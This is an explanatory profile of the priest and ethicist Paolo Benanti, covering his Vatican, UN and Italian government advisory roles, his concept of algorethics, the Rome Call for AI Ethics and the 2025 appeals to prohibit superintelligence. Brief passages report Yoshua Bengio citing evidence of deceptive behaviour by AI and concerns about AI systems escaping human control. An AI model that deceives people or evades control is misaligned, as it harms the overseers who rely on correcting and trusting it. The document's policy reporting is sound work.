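# Paolo Benanti on algorethics and the risk of superintelligence

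## Who is Paolo Benanti, and whom has he advised on AI?

Paolo Benanti, born in Rome in 1973, is an Italian Catholic priest, Franciscan friar and moral theologian who specialises in the ethics of technology. He has advised the Vatican, the United Nations and the Italian government on artificial intelligence, at one time advising all three at once. He is best known for "algorethics", his word for an ethics of algorithms that should shape the design and use of AI systems. In 2025 he signed two public texts calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is good reason to think it safe. Superintelligence means AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system could meet this definition without being conscious or having a will of its own.

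Benanti studied engineering before theology. According to the Associated Press' *The Vatican's top expert on AI ethics is a friar* (2024), he was a year short of a degree at Rome's Sapienza University when he left his studies and his girlfriend to join the Franciscans. He entered the Third Order Regular, one of several branches of the Franciscan family, in 1999 and became a priest ten years later. Profiles often credit him with a "background in engineering", which is fair, though he didn't finish the degree.

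Benanti completed a doctorate in moral theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome in 2012. His thesis, *The Cyborg*, dealt with the human body now that technology can alter it, and won a prize for work in public and social ethics. The same interest runs through his later writing. His biography in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* uses the phrase "techno-human condition" for the idea that humans have always lived by transforming the world with tools, so technology belongs to any account of what a human being is. In January 2024 he told the Italian parliament's broadcasting committee that the first club could open more coconuts or more skulls, and that every technology since has had the same double use (Commissione parlamentare Vigilanza RAI, *Resoconto stenografico n. 31*, 2024).

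He taught subjects including bioethics and moral theology at the Gregorian from 2008, mostly to students preparing for the priesthood. Sources differ on whether he still does. Biographies from Notre Dame's Lucy Institute (*RISE AI Conference*) and Georgetown's Berkley Center (*Paolo Benanti*) give 2025 as the end of his teaching there and describe him as an associate professor at LUISS, a private university in Rome. A 2026 interview, Decode39's *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown*, still introduces him as a professor at the Gregorian. The biographies are more likely to be right, since both give an end date and a new post.

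### What "the Pope's AI adviser" means

Benanti's main Vatican post is at the Pontifical Academy for Life, a body of scholars that studies bioethics and related questions for the Holy See. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then its president, made him a corresponding member in 2018, with particular responsibility for artificial intelligence. Pope Francis promoted him to ordinary member on 12 February 2021. The Vatican's announcement, *Resignations and Appointments, 12.02.2021* (2021), lists his academic fields as moral theology, bioethics and neuroethics, and does not mention AI.

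In November 2019, Francis had also appointed him a councillor of the Apostolic Penitentiary, a Vatican tribunal, and a consultant to the Pontifical Council for Culture, which then handled the Church's relations with the arts and sciences. Francis later merged the council into a larger department.

Benanti is also scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation, which Francis established to promote the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary set of principles from 2020. He already held that title in October 2023 (RenAIssance Foundation, 2023). Of his Vatican roles, this is the most clearly focused on AI.

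"Papal adviser on AI" describes what Benanti does. It is not the title of any of these posts, and no published appointment appears to create such an office. He told the Associated Press that in his meetings with Francis he helped "better clarify the more technical terms for the Holy Father", and the agency reported that his knowledge proved useful for a 2023 meeting between Francis and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. The Notre Dame and Georgetown biographies use "Vatican consultant", a vaguer term that is probably less likely to be wrong.

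Descriptions of Benanti's role have varied since Francis died in April 2025. In September 2025, a colleague who had drafted an appeal on AI with him called him a former adviser to Francis. Press reports from October 2026 call him an adviser to Francis's successor, Leo XIV. These descriptions are compatible, since he could have advised both popes. But the evidence that he personally advised Leo is thinner, because it rests on journalists' descriptions, with no account of particular meetings like the one the Associated Press gave for Francis. Benanti described his role more modestly when Decode39 asked him in 2026 about the work that led up to *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo's encyclical on AI. He said he had contributed to that work as scientific director of the foundation.

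### The UN advisory body

Benanti was appointed to the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which Secretary-General António Guterres introduced to reporters on 26 October 2023 (United Nations, *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Guterres's office had first suggested the idea in 2020. When the Pontifical Gregorian University (2023) announced Benanti's appointment, it counted 38 experts, but the UN's published roster has 39 names, including Guterres's technology envoy. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's state secretary for AI, and James Manyika of Google. Other members included executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, government officials, academics, campaigners, and Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of a Cambridge centre that studies risks to human survival. Benanti was the only Italian, and the only member whom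 the roster identifies by a religious order.

He described the assignment in a December 2023 interview with Vatican media, *L'Intelligenza Artificiale sia al servizio del bene comune*. He said Guterres had asked the members for a balanced picture of AI's benefits (better medical care, new forms of wealth) and its risks. They were then to offer a framework within which states could look for agreements based on shared values. The risks he picked out were growing inequality and chatbots' ability to tell stories. He argued that this ability also lets them sway public opinion, and that people could use them to stir up hatred or invent enemies.

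The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024), on 19 September 2024. Its members came from 33 countries, according to the IISD (2024), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The report described a "global governance deficit". It examined seven prominent international AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none.

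Their seven recommendations were fairly modest in institutional terms:

- an independent scientific panel, on the model of the one for climate change, that would report every year on AI's capabilities and risks;
- a policy dialogue among governments and other interested parties, twice a year;
- an exchange for technical standards, with a register of definitions;
- a network of centres to train officials and researchers and to give them access to computing power;
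- a global fund to help countries that cannot afford such resources;
- a framework for the data on which developers train AI;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to hold the rest together.

The members stopped short of proposing an international AI agency with powers to inspect and enforce. They wrote that nobody had yet made the case for one and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

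Extreme risks get only a few pages, near the end. The members reported meeting people in their consultations who expected boundless benefits and others who feared division, unemployment "and even extinction". They declined to judge between these views and chose to concentrate on near-term matters. A survey they commissioned in May 2024 is consistent with that focus. Of 348 AI experts in 68 countries, 78 per cent were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information and 75 per cent about states using AI in armed conflict, while fewer than half were as concerned about AI systems acting in unintended ways. But the question covered only the following 18 months, which would tend to reduce concern about slower or more speculative dangers.

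Still, the members listed longer-term developments that might justify a stronger institution: the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain, systems that nobody could trace back to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which they left undefined and thought absent from the AI of 2024. They cited the restrictions on human cloning as the kind of "red line" that AI research might one day need. They also warned that AI was developing so fast that waiting for a threat to appear could mean responding too late. They suggested keeping the question under review, with the scientific panel able to commission research on it. They did not propose a ban on developing superintelligence.

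It is hard to say how far this reflects Benanti's own view. The members served in a personal capacity, and the report is a majority consensus in which "no member is expected to endorse every single point". It does not attribute passages to individuals, and there is little public record of what he argued for apart from interviews like the one with Vatican media.

The UN has clearly carried out two of the seven recommendations, the panel and the dialogue, both of which Fudan University (2026) links to General Assembly resolution 79/325. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), the panel has 40 members and first met on 3 March 2026. It released a preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was much blunter than the advisory body had been two years earlier. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN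 scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said that scientists cannot yet rule out a catastrophe from more capable systems, whether the systems act alone or malicious people misuse them.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations (2026) has scheduled the next for New York in May 2027, so the Dialogue is meeting about once a year instead of twice. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies is perhaps the nearest thing to the AI office that the members wanted, but it services the Dialogue jointly with two UN agencies and the Secretary-General's own staff. Help for poorer countries has moved more slowly. In remarks that the United Nations (2026) published in July, Guterres was still promising to set out proposals on building capacity "soon".

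The advisory body was active in 2023 and 2024. Its job was to deliver recommendations in time for the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, and it did. Profiles from 2026 that list Benanti as a current member, including Decode39's, are out of date.

### Work for the Italian government

In Italy, Benanti has sat on several bodies with similar names, which press accounts tend to confuse. The best known is the commission on AI and information, which reporters nicknamed the "Algorithms Commission". Giorgia Meloni's government set it up to study the effects of AI on publishing and the news. Its first president, the former prime minister Giuliano Amato, announced his resignation on 5 January 2024, and Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary responsible for media and publishing, named Benanti to succeed him the same day, according to ANSA's *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission* (2024).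 L'Indipendente (2024), an Italian news site, pointed out that the commission answered to the government's publishing department, not the one for digital transformation. It likened the commission to a think tank and complained that its place in government was still unclear.

On 18 January, less than two weeks into the job, Benanti told a parliamentary committee, the Commissione parlamentare Vigilanza RAI, that three themes were emerging from his commission's work. First, some companies might try to run newsrooms without journalists, whom he considers essential to democratic opinion. Second, journalists depend on publishers that can survive commercially. Third, the large technology platforms select and distribute news much as an editor would, but without an editor's legal responsibilities. He said the commission would set out options and their limits, and politicians would decide.

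The commission's report appeared that spring as the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri's *Relazione sull'attività svolta*. In hearings that began in November 2023, before Benanti took the chair, the commission had heard from associations of publishers and journalists and from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Its most concrete proposal was that Italian law should require AI developers, and others along the supply chain, to keep an up-to-date register of the copyrighted news content they had used. Without one, a publisher would struggle to prove that a company had trained a model on its articles. The proposal went further than the European Union's AI Act, then close to adoption, which would require developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material.

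The commission also proposed creating a national authority or agency for AI and time-stamping editorial content, so that readers could check where an article came from and who was answerable for it. It had its own report time-stamped as a demonstration. The reception was mixed. Turrini (2024), an Italian lawyer and journalist, wrote that after some six months of work "we expected more", and noted that the commission had looked only at news and publishing. The commission's mandate limited it to those fields.

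Later in 2024, Barachini said in a video from the news agency Adnkronos (2024) that the government had drawn on the report for its AI bill, which dealt with copyright, the labelling of AI-generated content and a new crime of making deepfakes. The Senate approved the law on 17 September 2025, and Barachini thanked Benanti and his colleagues for their contribution to the text, the Italian news agency AGI (2025) reported. Both statements come from the politician whose department housed the commission. They make it likely that the commission had some influence on the law, but he did not say which clauses it shaped.

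Benanti's work on Italy's national AI strategy is separate and began earlier. According to the Lucy Institute, the Ministry of Economic Development picked him in late 2018 as one of thirty experts to help draw up a strategy. The institute also mentions an AI task force that assisted the Agency for Digital Italy. Under Meloni, he joined a new strategy committee at the request of Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for innovation. According to the Italian website Creatori di Futuro, he was an ordinary member of Butti's committee and president of a separate Meloni-era body, Barachini's commission on publishing. The parliamentary transcript uses the word "committee" for Barachini's commission too, which makes the two easier to confuse.

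Benanti chairs the ethics committee of the labour ministry's observatory on AI in the world of work, according to Decode39. He had already warned about AI's effect on employment in a December 2023 interview with Vatican media. He said that the first industrial revolution made many manual workers less necessary, and that AI would do much the same to the office jobs that sustain the middle class. He thought this could damage the cohesion of democratic states unless governments managed the change with an eye to social justice.

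## What is algorethics, and what did the Rome Call do with it?

Algorethics (in Italian *algoretica*), a blend of "algorithm" and "ethics", is Benanti's name for an ethics of algorithms. The term dates from 2018, when he published *Oracoli. Tra algoretica e algocrazia* ("Oracles: Between Algorethics and Algocracy") and *Le macchine sapienti* ("Wise Machines"). *Soc(AI)ety Seminars, Part 4*, a University of Notre Dame podcast episode from ThinkND, gives the same year, and a newspaper review on the website of the Italian publisher Laterza credits Benanti with the term. In a 2026 interview with Decode39, Benanti described the Rome Call as the document that introduced the concept, although the term had appeared in his own book title two years before the Call.

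Algocracy, the other word in that title, means rule by algorithm. The sociologist A. Aneesh had already used the term in the 2000s. Benanti contrasts it with algorethics and presents it as the condition to avoid. Under algocracy, automated systems would in effect determine who gets a job or a loan, and the people affected would have nobody to argue with.

### From values to code

*Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*, from the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, summarises a podcast in which Benanti gave a short version of his argument. He said that a machine that can grant or deny someone a bank loan, or affect their rights in a court, cannot just execute code. It also has "to understand human-produced ethical value". This requires people to put moral values into a "computable" form, because software can process nothing else.

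The last step is contested. In *Uno strumento affascinante e tremendo*, his address to the G7 leaders that June, Pope Francis (2024) said that an algorithm can examine only what people have expressed in numbers, and that it is neither objective nor neutral. He said a machine can choose among options by fixed criteria or statistical inference, but a decision takes practical wisdom and must stay with a human being. His successor, Pope Leo XIV, wrote in *Magnifica Humanitas* that "moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation", yet he still wanted developers to instil values in AI systems "as far as possible". On this view, designers can encode limits and priorities without assuming that the software judges right and wrong. This is probably the most defensible reading of algorethics, although Benanti also describes a machine that "understands" values, which suggests a stronger reading.

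To address the gap between values and numbers, Benanti has proposed that engineers build a sense of uncertainty into machines, so that a system that cannot establish whether it is protecting what people value must turn to a person. Engineers call this kind of arrangement a "human in the loop", a phrase Benanti used as the title of a 2022 book. In practice, the system expresses its uncertainty as a probability attached to its output, and the designer sets a range within which it must stop and refer the case to a person.

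Algorethics also has a social side. ThinkND's *Algorethics*, the web page for a seminar that Benanti gave in February 2024, describes a field of study that covers transparency, biased data and accountability, and aims for "competent and shared scrutiny" of technology. *Visit by Fr. Paolo Benanti, AI advisor to Pope Francis* (Grashorn, 2024) reports that he said at the seminar that the ethics of technology should give different stakeholders an active part in decisions about innovation. The word therefore covers both the technical task of getting values into software and the political task of deciding whose values to use and who checks the result. Much of the later argument about algorethics concerns how far the technical task can go without the political one.

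### A loan decision with a margin of doubt

Benanti's loan example illustrates the effect of a built-in margin of doubt. The figures here are invented. A bank receives 1,000 applications, and its software estimates each applicant's chance of repaying as a score from 0 to 100. The bank sets thresholds at 40 and 70 and sends everyone in between to a loan officer.

| Score | Who decides | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
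|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–100 | Software approves | 600 | 560 | 40 |
| 40–69 | Loan officer decides | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| 0–39 | Software refuses | 150 | 45 | 105 |

Suppose the bank had no middle band and used a single cut-off of 55. Of the 250 people with middling scores, the software would approve 140, of whom 45 would default. It would refuse the other 110, of whom 55 would have repaid. That makes 100 mistakes. Now suppose loan officers, who can ask for payslips and listen to explanations, get 200 of these 250 cases right. The mistakes in the middle band fall from 100 to 50, and the bank's total falls from 185 to 135.

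The remaining 85 mistakes lie outside the middle band, in cases no officer reviews: 40 loans to people who will default and 45 refusals of people who would have repaid. The bank will discover the bad loans when the payments stop, but it will never discover the mistaken refusals, because it never lends to those people. The records it uses to train the next version of the software will therefore contain nothing to correct that error.

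Bias makes this worse. Suppose 30 of the 45 live in one district, where the bank's staff used to mark down almost everyone who applied. Software trained on those records gives the district's residents low scores with high confidence, because the old records are consistent. A score of 20 is far from any threshold, so it triggers no review. Statistical uncertainty doesn't reveal that the data are unfair, because it measures only how firmly they support an answer.

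In her essay for *Intelligenza artificiale*, a 2026 dossier from the Italian Catholic website SettimanaNews, Kim Daniels describes the real case of Mary Louis, a Black tenant in Massachusetts who had paid her rent regularly for 16 years. When Louis applied for a new flat, the screening program SafeRent gave her a low score that left out her payment history and her housing voucher, and she did not get the flat. She and other tenants sued, and the case ended in a settlement in her favour.

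Catching errors of this kind takes checks that don't depend on the software flagging a case as uncertain. Pope Leo XIV asks that decisions on credit and jobs be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight" when algorithms influence them. In the example, a right of appeal would let any of the 45 bring their payslips to an officer. The bank could also have an officer review one refusal in ten, chosen at random. Of those 15 files, four or five on average would be wrongful refusals. Comparing error rates between districts might then expose the pattern.

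### The Rome Call

The Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry signed the Rome Call on 28 February 2020. Benanti described it, on the podcast of the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, as the blueprint for a "RenAIssance", a play on words with the letters AI in the middle. The original Renaissance had rediscovered the centrality of human beings, he said, and the new one would put them at the centre of AI. The text has six principles:

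- **Transparency:** AI systems must be explainable.
- **Inclusion:** developers must consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit.
- **Responsibility:** those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- **Impartiality:** they must not create bias or act on it.
- **Reliability:** AI systems must work dependably.
- **Security and privacy:** AI systems must work securely and respect their users' privacy.

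Signatories say they want to work together to promote algorethics, which the text defines through these principles. They also support better education about AI and new forms of regulation for riskier technologies, such as facial recognition. These are commitments of intent. The text does not require reporting or inspections and has no procedure for removing a signatory that ignores it, so each company judges its own compliance.

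Decode39 lists Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce among the companies that joined over the following years. Religious leaders joined too. Benanti's *The urgency of an algorethics* (2023) is a speech he gave to Jewish, Christian and Muslim representatives at an event on the Rome Call. The Vatican's RenAIssance Foundation sponsored the event with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and a commission of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel. Benanti argued that the ethical development of AI needs an interfaith approach because religions play a crucial part in shaping a world that puts human beings at the centre of development. In July 2024, leaders of 11 religions signed the Rome Call in Hiroshima, which an atomic bomb had destroyed in 1945. Religious leaders have no AI products to change, so their signatures mainly add moral authority and a much larger audience.

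The word "algorethics" spread more widely than the Rome Call itself. Pope Francis used it in an address to the Academy for Life dated the day of the first signing. In September 2023, Giorgia Meloni told the UN General Assembly that governments must ensure the "practical application" of algorethics, according to the Rome Call's *Algorethics at the UN* (2023). She also announced that AI would be a theme of Italy's G7 presidency in 2024. At the G7 summit in Puglia in June 2024, Francis welcomed the Rome Call and its support for the "ethical moderation" of algorithms, which he said he had called "algorethics".

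Parts of that speech resemble Benanti's work. Francis spoke of a "techno-human condition", and of flint knives that people used both to cut hides for clothing and to kill one another. Five months earlier, Benanti had used the example of a club to make the same point to the Italian parliament. These similarities suggest he influenced the speech, but they do not establish who drafted it.

### What critics object to

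Critics often complain that the principles in documents like the Rome Call are too general to settle a design choice. Impartiality is one example, and the figures here are again invented. A bank has 100 applicants from each of two districts, and 80 would repay in the first but only 60 in the second. Software that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve more applicants from the first district. One designer might call this impartial because the software holds every applicant to the same standard. Another might object that it entrenches a gap between the districts caused by past discrimination. To equalise the approval rates, the bank would have to refuse people in the first district who would repay or lend to people in the second who would default. Both designers can appeal to the Rome Call, which does not rank their claims.

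Pope Francis offered a reply of sorts at the G7. He said that people in a plural world may never agree on a single ranking of values, but they can find shared principles with which to work through their dilemmas. Archbishop Paglia took a similar line in March 2023. *Vincenzo Paglia appeals to the need for an ethics of algorithms* (Piccione, 2023) reports that he presented algorethics as "an orientation and guide" and not as an instrument of containment. This is a fair defence of having general principles, but the bank still needs somebody to choose between two kinds of fairness and answer for the choice, and the Rome Call does not assign that job to anyone in particular.

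The human in the loop may simply follow the machine's suggestion, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Pope Francis gave the example of software that helps magistrates decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. It predicts reoffending from data that can include ethnic origin, education, credit and even an old parking fine. He warned that the machine can end up making the decision in practice, partly because people subconsciously believe that the result of a calculation is certain. Leo adds that people find it hard to object to exclusion when it looks neutral and objective.

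In the loan example, the officers made 50 mistakes in 250 cases when they judged independently. If they followed the software in half of the cases, they would make about 75. If they followed it every time, they would make 100, as many as the software alone, and the review would only add delay. Defenders of human review can answer that the result depends largely on how a bank organises it. Managers can hide the score until the officer has reached a view, and they can track how often officers overrule the software. These measures are sensible, but they mean that human review needs checks of its own.

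A company can also use a voluntary pledge to improve its reputation while changing little about what it does. In 2019, a year before the Rome Call, the philosopher Luciano Floridi called this practice "ethics bluewashing". A company that signs the Rome Call gains a public association with the Vatican but takes on no enforceable duty. The laboratory that publicised Benanti's account of the Rome Call carries the name of IBM, one of the first signatories. His account may be accurate, but it is not independent evidence that the pledge works.

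There is little evidence that the Rome Call changed its signatories' conduct, and it is hard to find a clear case of one changing a product because of it. In June 2020, a little over three months after signing, IBM told the US Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. That decision fits the Rome Call well, but IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, presented it as a response to racial injustice in policing after the killing of George Floyd, and he cited the company's own principles.

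Supporters of the Rome Call can more plausibly claim that it gave companies, churches and governments a common vocabulary at an early stage. According to Decode39, the government of Vatican City State went beyond pledges in December 2024 by publishing AI guidelines that bind its own administration.

### Culmination or change of direction?

In 2026 a disagreement emerged over the standing of this work in the Church. Benanti told Decode39 that *Magnifica Humanitas* was the culmination of a path that began with the Rome Call. He said Leo had taken up what the Holy See's academic and diplomatic institutions had developed and raised it "to the level of universal teaching". Benanti helped to lead the earlier work, so he has some stake in the claim.

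Giovanni Tridente sees more of a break. His essay opens the SettimanaNews dossier. He wrote it before the encyclical's release on 25 May, predicting its direction from the announcement and from changes inside the Vatican. He argued that algorethics had been the dominant vocabulary of recent years and had brought the Church into the debate early, but was no longer enough because reality had outgrown the first formulas. He writes that the Academy for Life had "in some way monopolised" the Vatican's public discussion of AI, adding that he means this in the best sense. He does not name Benanti, but he almost certainly means him when he describes the most recognisable face of that first period as a Franciscan. He chooses Eric Salobir to represent the new period. Salobir is a Dominican and former banker who founded the Minerva Dialogues, a lower-profile forum for exchange between the Church and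 the technology world.

Tridente's main evidence is the commission on AI that Leo set up in May 2026. Spadaro (2026) writes in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary that shares the encyclical's title, that the commission brings together seven Vatican institutions, which take turns coordinating it. The Vatican's department for integral human development, which deals with matters such as poverty, migration and peace, goes first. Tridente dates the commission to 12 May, while Spadaro dates it to the day after Leo signed the encyclical, which would be 16 May. One may be the date of the Pope's decision and the other the date of its publication. Tridente argues that the new arrangement takes AI away from a single circle with "a single vocabulary" and a single network of advisers. Rotating coordination supports this claim, since it stops any one institution from controlling the subject, but it is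 weaker evidence that the Church's teaching has changed.

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical discusses AI at length, but the English version does not use the word "algorethics" or name the Rome Call. In a note on earlier Church contributions, Leo cites *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document on AI from January 2025, and several texts by Francis, including the G7 speech, in which Francis praised both algorethics and the Rome Call. The encyclical is therefore linked to them only indirectly.

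Leo writes that "it is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract", and he asks for robust laws, independent oversight and informed users. He is wary of "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act on human values, when only a few people choose those values. He wants the ethical frameworks behind AI to be subject to public discussion and shared standards of social justice. A company could sign the Rome Call and carefully write its own values into its software without subjecting them to either. But Leo also asks developers to embed values in their work with transparency and responsibility, which is very close to what the signatories promised in 2020.

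Benanti and Tridente are closer than the word "culmination" suggests. Tridente expected the encyclical to return algorethics to its place as an "initial exploration", not to shelve it. And Benanti, in the same interview with Decode39, said that the problem today is "not the algorithm itself" but the concentration of computing power in a few private hands without democratic accountability. That is closer to Leo's emphasis than to Benanti's earlier talk of making values computable. Benanti has good reason to claim continuity of principle, but "culmination" is a strong word for the encyclical. Leo discusses AI in it without mentioning the Rome Call, and he asks for enforceable rules, which the Rome Call lacks.

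## What did Benanti sign in 2025, and what do the texts demand?

Benanti signed two texts on superintelligence in 2025. He helped to write the first, the Rome appeal of 12 September, which is separate from the Rome Call. The Future of Life Institute, a US-based organisation that campaigns against the dangers of AI, launched the second, the much shorter Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October. Both texts demand that nobody develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public accepts it.

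### The Rome appeal

The appeal, whose full title is "Fraternity in the Age of AI", came out of the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, a Vatican-sponsored event on 12 and 13 September. According to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges 'covenant of humanity'* (2025), the first day consisted of 15 roundtables around Rome on subjects from agriculture to sport, and one of them dealt with AI.

Work on the text had started months earlier. The journalist Riccardo Luna coordinated the group, and Benanti was its scientific coordinator. Luna said the process took 100 days in a message for *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), an issue of the Italian newsletter LeggeZero, which is written by one of the drafters. One version of the appeal, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), lists 18 drafters. They include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey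 Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI; the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell; the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, then president of the Future of Life Institute.

After several online meetings, most of the group finished the text around a long table in the Vatican, with Hinton and Harari following remotely. LeggeZero describes a line-by-line debate, heated at times, in which the drafters cut adjectives, argued over commas and discussed what "superintelligence" meant. Another drafter, the investor Conny Boersch, had expected to talk mainly about opportunities. In *What I Learned About Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican*, he recalls that the discussion focused on the risks and that defence and security caused lively debate. He adds that he does not fully agree with every recommendation. A drafter's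 name on the appeal is therefore weak evidence that he would defend every line of it.

The debate over "superintelligence" probably influenced the wording. *Fraternity in the age of AI* puts the term in quotation marks and attributes it to "many in the AI research community". The paper uses it for "agentic" technologies (systems that can pursue goals by themselves) with the potential to surpass human intelligence.

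The appeal has 11 principles and "red lines". The clause on superintelligence comes under the second, which holds that AI must remain a tool and never become an authority. Much of the rest concerns AI that already exists or soon could:

- AI systems must never make life-or-death decisions, whether in war, policing, border control, healthcare or the courts.
- Governments must not grant AI legal personhood or rights.
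- Independent testing must take place before deployment and throughout a system's life.
- Nobody should use AI for social scoring or unwarranted mass surveillance.
- Nobody should monopolise its benefits.

The drafters also assert a right to live free of AI. To enforce the red lines, they ask for a binding international treaty and an independent oversight institution "with enforcement powers". LeggeZero compares this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggests it could inspect large AI laboratories. A year earlier, the UN advisory body on which Benanti sat had declined to propose such an agency.

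The drafters, who called themselves an independent roundtable, addressed the appeal to Pope Leo XIV, "all Global Leaders" and "all People of Good Will". Although they wrote it in the Vatican, the appeal is a request to the Pope and does not express Church teaching.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would end only with both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

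A short note above the demand explains that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, which has raised concerns about human economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and dignity, loss of control, national security and "even potential human extinction". The stated purpose is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush, so that people who hold this view know that others hold it too. Benanti's signature does not show how likely he considers extinction, since somebody could sign because of the threat to jobs or dignity and think extinction very unlikely.

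The signatories are politically mixed. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as Bengio, Hinton and Russell. Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Irish president Mary Robinson also signed. Most heads of the leading AI companies did not. Harrison Dupré's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk among the missing names. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* counts researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories.

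### Did Benanti sign the Statement?

Benanti almost certainly signed the call for a prohibition in 2025, since the institute's press release lists "Papal AI Advisor Paolo Benanti" as a notable signatory. The web copy of the release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is now dated 27 March 2026, but the release is older: Fortune (2025) quoted Tegmark's words from it on 22 October 2025, the day of the launch.

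The Jakarta Post (2025) named Benanti as a supporter the same day. So did L'Indipendente's *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la Superintelligenza Artificiale* (2025), which also named Luna and the Italian MEP Brando Benifei. Neither appears in the press release, so the reporter had probably looked at the list of signatories. These reports add little independent confirmation, because the list also comes from the Future of Life Institute. But the institute says it checks published signatures by email and has a staff member review them, and Benanti does not appear to have disowned his.

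Benanti also does not appear to have commented publicly on signing. The closest he has come is his essay *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, which sets out both conditions without mentioning the Statement. William Jones, who works for the institute, went further in Compact and wrote that Benanti had made clear "we must not proceed in building superintelligence". Jones leaves out the conditions. Benanti's own wording would permit development once scientists and the public were satisfied.

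### How the two texts compare

| | Rome appeal | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "superintelligence" | Agentic technologies with the potential to surpass human intelligence | AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Demand | Development "should not be allowed" | "A prohibition" on development |
| Scientific condition | "Broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" | The same words |
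| Public condition | "Clear and broad public consent" | "Strong public buy-in" |
| Enforcement | Binding treaty and an oversight institution | Not specified |
| Other limits on AI | Ten further principles | None |

The two texts share a run of 11 words in the scientific condition, which is probably not a coincidence. Tegmark is an obvious link, since he helped draft the appeal 40 days before his institute launched the Statement. Bengio, Hinton and Russell also worked on the first text and signed the second. It is still unclear who wrote the phrase. Tegmark may have brought it to Rome, the group may have composed it there and the institute reused it, or both texts may draw on an earlier draft. The Statement contained little that Benanti had not already accepted in September.

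The public conditions differ more than they seem to. "Consent" suggests that people make a decision, perhaps through a vote or a legislature, whereas favourable opinion polls might be enough for "buy-in". However, the Statement defines superintelligence more clearly, which matters because a ban needs a clear threshold. The institute blurred that threshold in its press release, which refers to AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a lower bar than the Statement's "essentially all".

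*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute and many other groups endorsed that March, repeats the demand but requires consensus that superintelligence "can" be developed safely, where both 2025 texts use "will". Benanti's essay also uses "can". The difference could matter if scientists agreed that a safe method exists but doubted that a company in a hurry would use it. The ban might then lapse under the 2026 condition, but it would stay in place under the 2025 one.

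### Who would judge, and who would enforce?

Neither text names anyone to decide whether scientists agree. The most plausible candidate is the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Holy See (2026) welcomed the panel's mission to publish evidence-based assessments, in a statement that thanked its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio helped draft the Rome appeal and Ressa endorsed it, so opponents could fairly object that both chairs already favour a ban. But they are only two of 40 members, and assessing evidence is a different job from issuing permits. Someone would also have to decide how broad a "broad" consensus must be. If nine experts in ten had to agree, a small minority could keep the ban in force for decades.

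The institute has used polls to show what the public thinks. In the one that accompanied the Statement, 64 per cent of US adults thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which seems to count everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race, including people with no firm view. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) describes a later survey, which asked 1,004 likely US voters to consider pairs of opposing statements. In that survey, 69 per cent favoured a prohibition until superintelligence is proven safe. These polls are decent evidence that Americans are wary, but a campaigning organisation published them and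 they cover only the United States. They also measure support for the ban, and neither text specifies what level of support would be enough to end it.

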